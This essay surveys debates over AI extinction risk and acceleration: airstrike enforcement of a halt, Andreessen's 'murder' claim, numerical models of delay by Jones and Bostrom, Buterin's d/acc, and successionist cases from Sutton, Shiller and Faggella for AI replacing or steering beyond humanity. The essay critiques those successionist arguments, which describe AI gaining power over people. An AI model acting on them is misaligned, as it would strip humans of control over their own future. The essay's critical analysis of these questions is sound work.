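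Whether the airstrikes make sense depends on numbers that Yudkowsky did not give. Suppose that bombing a data centre carried a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 4 billion people. The expected death toll would be 400 million, or 5% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the strike would be worth that risk if the data centre had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone and nothing milder would stop it. Many people who think AI might kill everyone someday would put the chance for any single data centre much lower. Yudkowsky thought everyone's death was the obvious result of building superhuman AI, so for him the risk was clearly worth taking.

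Most readers did not accept the argument of Yudkowsky's essay calling for AI to be shut down. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the essay came up at a White House press briefing. Another commenter was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, and saw this as a reason to take warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

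### Lawful force and private violence

Some critics called the essay an incitement to violence. Yudkowsky replied the next day that every law rests on force and that he had been honest about this. He said that lawful force differs from unlawful force, even though laws can be unjust. A city councillor who enforces a bad planning rule relies on the police, but it would be absurd to shoot him and call him the violent one.

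Yudkowsky (2026) developed the distinction three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after an attack on the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that people can predict and avoid the force a well-run state uses, whereas a private attacker follows rules that nobody else can learn. People know, for example, that if they pay their taxes, the state will not come for them.

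He also argued that private violence could not work. AI companies would replace any researcher or executive they lost, and the chips would go to a competitor. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he wrote, would make everyone die slightly later rather than reduce deaths by 5%. He argued that only a worldwide ban could help, and that only states could enforce it.

One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. This reader argued that when Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to legitimacy came from following rules that the king was breaking. Another was uneasy that the case against terrorism seemed to depend on terrorism being useless. Yudkowsky's separate answer to that is that people should not trust themselves to decide when the ends justify the means. This argument is safer because it would still hold if some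 researcher turned out to be irreplaceable.

The distinction is also weakest in the case where he needs it most, a strike on a country that never signed the treaty. Such a strike would be predictable if the allies announced it beforehand, and avoidable if the country gave up its data centre. It is harder to call it lawful, because North Korea, his own example, would be facing a rule made by other countries.

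His complaint about being misquoted is fair, though. He never proposed "nuking datacenters", and the essay did not specify nuclear strikes or bombings by private individuals. He once imagined, off the cuff, a treaty enforced with nuclear weapons, but a comment on the 2026 essay quotes him withdrawing the remark and apologising for it.

### Twenty-two words in May

Two months after the essay, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Yudkowsky's plan would have required the company heads who signed the statement to stop their main work.

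| Part of the move | Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | One writer | Researchers and the heads of AI companies |
| What faces the threat | Everyone, and all other life on Earth | Humanity |
| What poses the threat | Superhuman AI, if anyone builds it under present conditions | AI |
| What measure the speaker wants | A worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary | "A global priority", with no measure specified |
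| Who must accept it | Governments, and voters who can press them | Nobody in particular |

The sentence named no enemy and called for no specific action, so people who wanted a ban could sign it alongside people who wanted their own careful companies to build the technology first. Altman had written about the threat in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a blog post from that year in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

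The statement's vagueness made it hard to use against anyone, but it also left the argument about what to do unresolved. People who agreed that the risk belonged beside nuclear war could still disagree about whether to respond with a safety institute or a missile strike.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord were still calling their opponents "proponents of deceleration". That phrase describes a position, whereas the labels "decel" and "doomer" describe a person. By early 2024, after OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman, Prospect was telling a general audience that people who feared AI might destroy humanity "are known as 'doomers'" and that the accelerationists opposed them. An introduction to an interview with Verdon by Lonsdale, a technology investor, describes e/acc as a response to the "degrowth and doomer movements". This lumps together doubts about economic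 growth and doubts about superintelligence.

The labels "doomer" and "decel" describe people's views poorly. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at 99% are both doomers, though they may want quite different policies. Altman's 2015 blog post would make him a doomer too. "Decel" suggests a dislike of progress in general, but Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology if that did not complicate the ban. *e/acc towards what?* objects that people called decels want to know where acceleration is going, not to reduce it.

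Names like these let people avoid answering an argument. According to a reply in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, e/acc supporters sincerely see "AI Doomers" as standing in the way of longer lives, prosperity and the settlement of the galaxy. When people use "doomer" to mean an obstacle, they rarely discuss whether the doomer's prediction is correct. Safety advocates do something similar, though more politely. Yudkowsky now calls his side "anti-extinction", which suggests that the other side is in favor of extinction.

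By 2026, people with opposite views on violence were being called "doomers". A critic quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) used the word for Yudkowsky, who wants states to enforce a treaty and begs his followers not to hurt anyone. Two days earlier, in the headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Fortune had used it for the suspect.

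## October 2023 onward: the argument that slowing AI kills people

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) went beyond accelerationists' earlier insults and accused people who wanted to slow AI of causing deaths. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder". Others have since developed far more careful versions of the argument, some of which should trouble anyone who wants a long pause.

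### Andreessen's list of enemies

Both remarks come at the end of a passage about medicine. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and AI could achieve together. He expects AI to deal with scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire. He doesn't estimate how many lives this would save, or when. He also makes no exceptions, so "any deceleration" covers a week of safety testing as well as a worldwide ban.

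Andreessen also does not consider that slowing down might save lives. "Existential risk" appears once in the manifesto, first in a list of a dozen names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Andreessen believes that people "will always be the masters of technology", but he offers no argument for this. If it were certain, there would be no AI takeover to guard against, and a slowdown would have drawbacks but no benefits.

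Andreessen is clear that he wants humans around. He hopes for 50 billion of them or more, and says that markets and technology together may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Jezos and bayeslord, who wrote the founding text of e/acc, made no such commitment in it, yet they are the first two names on his list of "patron saints".

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". Most of the enemies he lists fit that description, including stagnation, central planning, and the precautionary principle of holding back a new technology until there is good reason to think it safe. Others are harder to separate from the people who hold them, such as the "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and "more suffering and death" that he attributes to "our elites".

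His proposed response to them is mild. He will explain that their fears are unwarranted, help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain" and invite them to join him. This is condescending, but he doesn't ask anyone to bar them from anything. It also doesn't fit with the word "murder", which requires a person who commits it. If the people who slow AI aren't bad, the most he can say is that they are making a deadly mistake.

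404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* complained that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since hardly anyone opposes technology in general, and that investors like him gain from keeping the public out of decisions about it. His financial interest is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode.

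### The missing steps

The manifesto asserts a conclusion without most of the reasoning. A complete version would go roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI delays this, so some people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. Those who slow AI can foresee these deaths.
4. Foreseeably blocking a rescue is morally the same as killing.
5. Nothing that a slowdown achieves is important enough to justify the deaths.
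6. Slowing AI is therefore a form of murder.

Andreessen supplies the claims about lives and the conclusion, and leaves the reader to fill in the rest.

Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A researcher who resigns from an AI company because the work frightens her is at worst failing to save people. The same is true of an investor who puts $100 million into a cryptocurrency when it could have gone into drug discovery, and nobody calls him a murderer.

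A government that bans AI does more than this, because it stops other people from attempting a rescue. Blocking an ambulance is much closer to killing than failing to call one, and this is the best case for Andreessen's word, "murder". But the reason for blocking it matters. Suppose a police officer stops an ambulance because she thinks its brakes have failed and it is heading for a crowd. If the patient inside dies, she hasn't murdered him, even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

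Drug regulators make this kind of decision all the time. Whenever a life-saving drug goes through a long trial, some patients die who would have lived if they had got it sooner. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. In countries that had approved it, thousands of babies were born with severely malformed limbs. Her decision would have been just as reasonable if the drug had proved harmless, because she had to make it before anyone knew whether the drug was safe.

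Murder also usually requires an intention to kill, or at least a reckless disregard for life, and people who back a pause don't want anyone to die during it. An accelerationist could reply that foreseen deaths are bad enough even if nobody intends them. But the same standard would then apply to a company that builds AI while believing there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. Such a company doesn't intend to kill anyone, but a 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths.

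The deaths from delaying AI are hard to foresee in any detail. A minister who holds up a proven malaria vaccine for a year can estimate how many children will die, but nobody can do that for an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for anyone who believes that superintelligence would cure ageing, as some safety advocates do. If they are right about the cure, they know roughly how many people would die because of a delay, so they need a reason why the delay is worth those deaths.

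### Whether slower frontier models mean slower medicine

So far AI has helped medical researchers more visibly than it has lowered death rates. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) mentions its use in protein folding, drug discovery and reading images. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a drug, but the drug must still go through years of trials.

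Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects even systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If trials are the bottleneck, delaying AI by a year might delay a treatment by much less than a year.

A slowdown could also leave much of medical AI unaffected. A limit on the largest general-purpose training runs need not apply to specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exemption for biology even in his call for a worldwide shutdown. A freeze at today's level would let doctors and chemists keep their current tools.

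*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because progress in most other fields will come to depend on AI. The argument has some merit, since a chemist may gain as much from a general model that writes her code and reads the literature as from one that predicts how proteins fold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the world would forgo some beneficial AI capabilities.

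Whether slowing AI kills people therefore depends on which deaths the accelerationist has in mind. Better scans and faster drug discovery could probably continue even if frontier development halted. A cure for ageing might need superintelligence, which safety advocates want to delay. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to be an existential risk in the same situation in which it brings enormous gains. This makes the risk harder to dismiss for people who expect AI to save more lives.

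### The cost of a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would have prevented half of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. The table shows how this figure changes with different assumptions.

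| What AI would prevent, and what counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths, about 2% of the total | 1.2 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.015 |
| 10% of deaths | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 |
| Half of deaths | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 |
| All deaths | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
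| Half of deaths, counted in life-years | 300 million life-years | 328 billion life-years | 0.09 |
| Half of deaths, with 100 billion future people counted | 30 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.03 |

Counting life-years instead of lives makes delay look less harmful because most people who die are old. In the table, preventing a death is assumed to give that person ten more years, while extinction is assumed to take 40 years from the average person. If AI cured ageing, each person it saved might gain centuries. But extinction would then take centuries from everyone else too, so the break-even point would be roughly the same as when counting lives.

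Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference. At today's birth rate, 100 billion more people will be born in about 750 years, a small number compared with the populations considered in "Astronomical Waste". Someone who values those people's lives as much as the lives of people alive today will accept a year's delay for almost any reduction in risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this reasoning.

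For someone who counts only people alive today, the case for delaying AI by a year depends on how much safer the delay would make it. *An International Agreement* reports that many people put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. If AI would otherwise have prevented half of all deaths during that year, the delay must remove about one twenty-seventh of this risk to break even. If the risk is only 1%, the delay must remove more than a third of it, which is a large reduction to expect from one year.

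The argument about lost lives is strong against a long pause, though weak against a short one that achieves something. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a thirty-year halt would lead to 900 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk by 11 percentage points to save as many people. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify such a halt even if it made AI perfectly safe, unless they gave weight to future people or thought AI would prevent fewer deaths.

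A pause might also achieve nothing, or make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mathematically models a lab deciding when to stop and learn. The model includes the danger from existing systems, which continues during the pause. Pausing for a month is worthwhile only if a month's research removes more danger from later development than existing systems cause in that month. The lab may also have more computing power when it resumes, and so move faster than it would have before.

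### How much risk Jones would accept

Jones started with a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose result surprised him, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. He then developed it into two models and published them in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In the simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's annual consumption. Under this model, society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing something worth ten years' consumption then cancels out the 10% gain.

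How long Jones recommends using the AI depends on how quickly extra money stops mattering, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, doubling your income does you the same amount of good however rich you already are. In that case, he recommends using the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, there is a limit to how good money can make your life, and he recommends stopping after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

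If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start. Growth of 10% would justify that risk only if a year of life were worth less than five years' consumption, and it is already worth six.

The other model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that Jones would accept.

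| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, because people who already live comfortably gain too little from more wealth to risk their lives for it. Longer lives can justify more risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of dying. The accelerationists' case is therefore much stronger when it is about medicine than when it is about growth.

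Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI doesn't reduce ordinary deaths, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because each future generation would live longer too. In Jones's simplest example, AI doubles the length of every life while the number of births stays the same. A total utilitarian would then accept a 50% chance of extinction, since a 50% chance of a future twice as large is worth as much as the certainty of a future without AI.

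That last result is hard to believe, and it assumes the only choice is to adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until research has lowered the risk. If waiting a few decades would give people the longer lives at a 5% risk, almost nothing would justify taking a 50% risk today. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the original code and revealed cases where pausing was best.

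Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same, but in the second case a society survives, and he grants that many people instinctively treat extinction as worse. He has since written a paper, listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), on how much to spend on lowering the risk.

### Bostrom's patient

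In 2003 Bostrom argued that, if future generations count, reducing extinction risk could justify very long delays. In 2026 he asked what timing would be best for people who are alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

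He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that if it works, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

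"Never" is a weak alternative, though, since few people who want a pause want it to last forever. Bostrom's better model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
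| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when research is slow but still useful. If it is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement.

The table assumes that the best time to launch superintelligence is when the risk that everyone dies has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*). Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which research shrinks the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Under this rule, a world that starts at 20% should wait only eight months and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

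That result depends heavily on the death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, whatever their age. In reality about 0.7% do, because many people are young and most deaths come later. Under the same rule, the real figure would delay the launch by eleven and a half years, until the risk is about 6%. That overstates the wait, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, whereas a constant 0.7% would give the average person another 137 years. The right wait under his other assumptions is somewhere between eight months and eleven and a half years, so the model is a poor guide to whether a pause of five years, for example, is too long.

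Bostrom's results can also flip when he changes how much people care about the distant future. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Bostrom says such changes shift the results without overturning them, which is true of most of his cases but not this one.

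His more detailed models separate the years before AGI from any pause after it. He expects safety to improve fastest just after developers build AGI, because researchers learn more from the actual system than from its predecessors. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests, which let developers launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

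An 85-year-old may have nothing to lose from an early launch of superintelligence, but a healthy ten-year-old could lose seventy years of life. Bostrom accepts this and argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain. But the comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to risk an operation, while whoever launches superintelligence imposes a risk on other people, including the ten-year-old.

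Bostrom also says that if a treatment that didn't require superintelligence were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today would still be alive then. AI systems built for medicine could therefore reduce the need to hurry towards superintelligence, and an accelerationist who cares mainly about saving lives should welcome that.

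In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, cheaper hardware might lead to a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026) summed up the paper less cautiously in the newsletter *Import AI 445* as "we should go for it". In what appears to be his own comment on a forum copy of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people's interests was correct, or that it was the view he would endorse overall.

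In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests the paper is about, and he wants to wait because he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with much of the manifesto. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes passages in which he calls the costs of even a decade's delay "incredibly high" and says he is uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down.

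But he describes AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and become the planet's "new apex species", and he takes the possibility of extinction seriously. He also fears what people could do with AI that stays under control. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to obey them, and an army of robots would remove that check.

Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, would slow an epidemic without giving anyone a weapon. He prefers this to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well. He cites Switzerland, which is hard to invade but easy to trade with, as a place where good defences have helped freedom survive.

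This is a good reply to Andreessen because it rejects the choice between accelerating everything and letting people die. A government could pay for vaccines and faster clinical trials while restricting the most dangerous AI. Nielsen, a scientist who mostly admires the essay, adds that societies have given up profitable technologies such as asbestos and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, without anyone concluding that they had turned against progress.

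Defence may not be enough, however. Societies have usually invented protections after seeing the damage, which works only if they survive it. AI could also favour attackers. For example, training a system to manipulate people may be easier than training one to protect them from manipulation. Buterin says that maximising profit won't automatically produce protective technologies, but Nielsen notes that he doesn't explain how to change markets so that they reward them.

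By January 2025 Buterin was willing to go further. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also proposed a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%. Without exceptions, a cut that deep would stop much medical research along with the race to superintelligence.

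## 2015 to 2026: the case for an AI successor and against permanent human control

Andreessen, Bostrom and Buterin disagree about how fast AI should arrive, but all three ask what it would do for humans. Successionists think that question is too narrow. They ask what kind of mind should exist in a million years, and they doubt that it has to be human.

They hold this view for different reasons. Some think humans will lose control to AI whatever anyone does. Others think AIs could live better lives than humans, or that a wiser mind should be in charge. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

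### Sutton's four steps

Rich Sutton has been talking about AI succeeding humans for more than a decade. In a 2015 talk, according to Jacobin, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence". He also told Jacobin that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

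He set out his reasoning in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He presented the same four steps to an audience in Shanghai that month, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

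Patel accepted all four. Progress since 2015 has made the two about research much easier to believe, but the other two are shakier.

Countries can agree on a single issue without a world government. They got rid of most CFCs while disagreeing about much else. Sutton's best answer would be that a ban on superintelligence has to hold every year, because someone only has to build it once for the ban to fail. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. This is a good reason to expect superintelligence eventually, but it has little bearing on whether to build it this decade.

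The claim that the most intelligent gain power is true between species, as when humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. It is much less true among humans, because highly intelligent people often work for others who hold more power, as physicists tend to work for presidents. A superintelligence might have the kind of power over us that we have over chimpanzees, but how it used that power would still depend on its goals.

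The phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" in Sutton's conclusion also covers two very different outcomes: augmentation, in which our descendants might have excellent memories, and replacement, in which everyone is dead. He grouped the two together in an earlier talk as well. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes his goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. His four steps give no reason to expect replacement rather than augmentation.

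### Whether to welcome something inevitable

If Sutton is right that some kind of succession is coming, people have good reason to prepare for it and to stop wasting effort on preventing it forever. But his prediction, like e/acc's claim about the "will of the universe", doesn't give people a reason to welcome succession.

Sutton gave Patel separate reasons for being glad. He said people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and AI would mean they had succeeded. He also thinks AI is a major step for the universe, in which dust became stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, so parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood a mind could improve it on purpose. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. He considers the present state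 of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes it. In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton recommended greeting AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The point about design doesn't fit today's AI very well, because developers train these systems on huge amounts of data and then struggle to find out how they work.

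Patel also objected that kinship is little reason to trust a successor with power. The Nazis were human, he said, but anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand power to them. He added that a Russian sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him. Sutton replied that people should avoid "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from being here first, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go their way. But building a superintelligence also imposes some people's choice about the future on a far larger number who didn't make it.

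Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession will happen whatever people want, since it would then be imposed on those who don't want it.

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to go on "playing dice with humanity's future". He said he would make it a crime to build AIs that could overpower humans and had their own self-interest by design. His ban would apply to building such systems, so it would not stop Sutton from giving talks.

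### Shiller's artificial children

A better argument for succession would explain why anyone should want it. The philosopher Derek Shiller tried to do that in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with everything that matters morally about ours, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

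His moral argument starts with harm to the future, as in climate change. Suppose we keep burning coal and the world of 2200 is miserable. If we had stopped, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people of 2200 would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people think we would have done wrong anyway, which suggests that we have duties about how well future lives go, whoever lives them.

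Shiller then argues that nobody can draw a principled line between making the future worse and failing to make it better. He arrives at his Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller argues that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that artificial people might get far more out of them than we do. He concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

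He expects readers to object that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. He answers that designers could include whatever amount of imperfection is best, and that evolution is very unlikely to have hit on that amount by luck. He adds that nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that getting out of debt will mean more to them. He grants that we could perhaps improve humans instead, but argues that evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair and that improved humans would still need farmland. Some people value humanity for its contribution to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than we do, and that a "token number" of humans could stay on in small communities.

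Shiller concedes more than he seems to notice in his remark about small communities. If these communities would use a trivial share of the world's resources, his argument supports having far fewer humans, but it doesn't support having none.

It is also unclear whether the loss to us would be small. Many people care deeply about whether anyone like them will carry on. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial beings could provide that continuation. If he is right, the last humans would lose less than it seems. But his argument supports creating such beings, and it works just as well if humans survive alongside them.

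Shiller's argument depends most on its assumption about consciousness. He doesn't defend it at length, and he calls it "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. Someone who maximises expected wellbeing could still favour replacing humanity despite that doubt. If artificial lives produced ten times as much wellbeing from the same resources, and had a 20% chance of being conscious, replacement would double the expected total, but with an 80% chance of leaving a world with nobody conscious in it. By Bostrom's 2003 argument for accepting long delays, even a strict total utilitarian should wait until we understand consciousness much better.

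### Whether anyone has to die

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to end humanity. People could instead choose to have artificial children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He wouldn't stop anyone from having biological children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the "good and decent thing" to do.

So in his version, nobody has to die sooner than they otherwise would. It would be slow, though. If each generation were half the size of the last, going from 8.2 billion people to one would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

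Replacing humanity voluntarily would also require everyone to agree. If 99% of people stopped having children, the remaining 1% would number 82 million. If their descendants also wanted large families and the population grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8.2 billion in about 460 years. A truly voluntary replacement therefore probably wouldn't end in extinction. To guarantee extinction, somebody would have to stop the people who kept having children.

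The argument about resources is also hard to limit to newborns. A thirty-year-old, like a newborn, eats food and takes up land that an artificial person could put to better use. Only Shiller's condition that sacrifices be small and unforced protects the thirty-year-old. The artificial successors would have to keep to that condition for centuries, long after they had become stronger than the people it protects.

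Some people object even to a peaceful handover. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This is very different from apes evolving into humans, because the chimpanzees leave no descendants. The sterilisation makes the example unfair to Shiller, who wouldn't force anyone, but the difference would remain without it. But a commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* feels no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to one of posthuman AIs, because neither would be "us".

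### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella runs a company that does market research on AI. He argues that the point of building AGI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The idea dates from at least May 2024, when a safety group discussed it with him on its podcast, in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). His own interview series, which includes *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

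1. Consciousness, and the value that comes with it, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humans carry it at the moment, but we may not be the best carriers.
3. An AI could spread it much further and experience kinds of good that we can't imagine.
4. Whatever can do the most for value should steer the future.
5. We should therefore build such a mind and let it take over, even if humans don't survive.

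*Alignment and succession* distinguishes between taking decisions about the future away from humans and having a future in which no humans are left to experience anything. This argument combines the two, but a wise AI could run a planet full of people. To argue for a planet without people, Faggella also needs something like Shiller's argument about resources.

Even the part of the argument about steering has a gap. We let pilots fly planes because they know how, but passengers choose the destination. A really wise mind might also know the best destination, but humans would have to recognise its wisdom before handing over control. If our moral judgment is good enough for that, we are less hopeless than the argument implies. If it isn't, we might give the universe to a persuasive fraud. A weak chess player can recognise a grandmaster by losing to her, but ethics has no comparable test of who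 is wiser.

Faggella says the successor should increase "potentia". *Alignment and succession* explains why people who want a single measure of value end up inventing words for it. The usual measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing, and random noise scores highest. Entropy is highest in a thin cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a motionless universe at absolute zero. A mind that maximised any of these would make a future that nobody wants, and potentia avoids this problem only because it is too vague to calculate.

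One commenter thinks this is unfair to Faggella and takes potentia to mean life growing more complex while respecting individuals. On this reading, the question is what kind of process should shape the future, and species needn't compete. This idea is more attractive, but a liberal democracy could adopt it without handing power to anyone.

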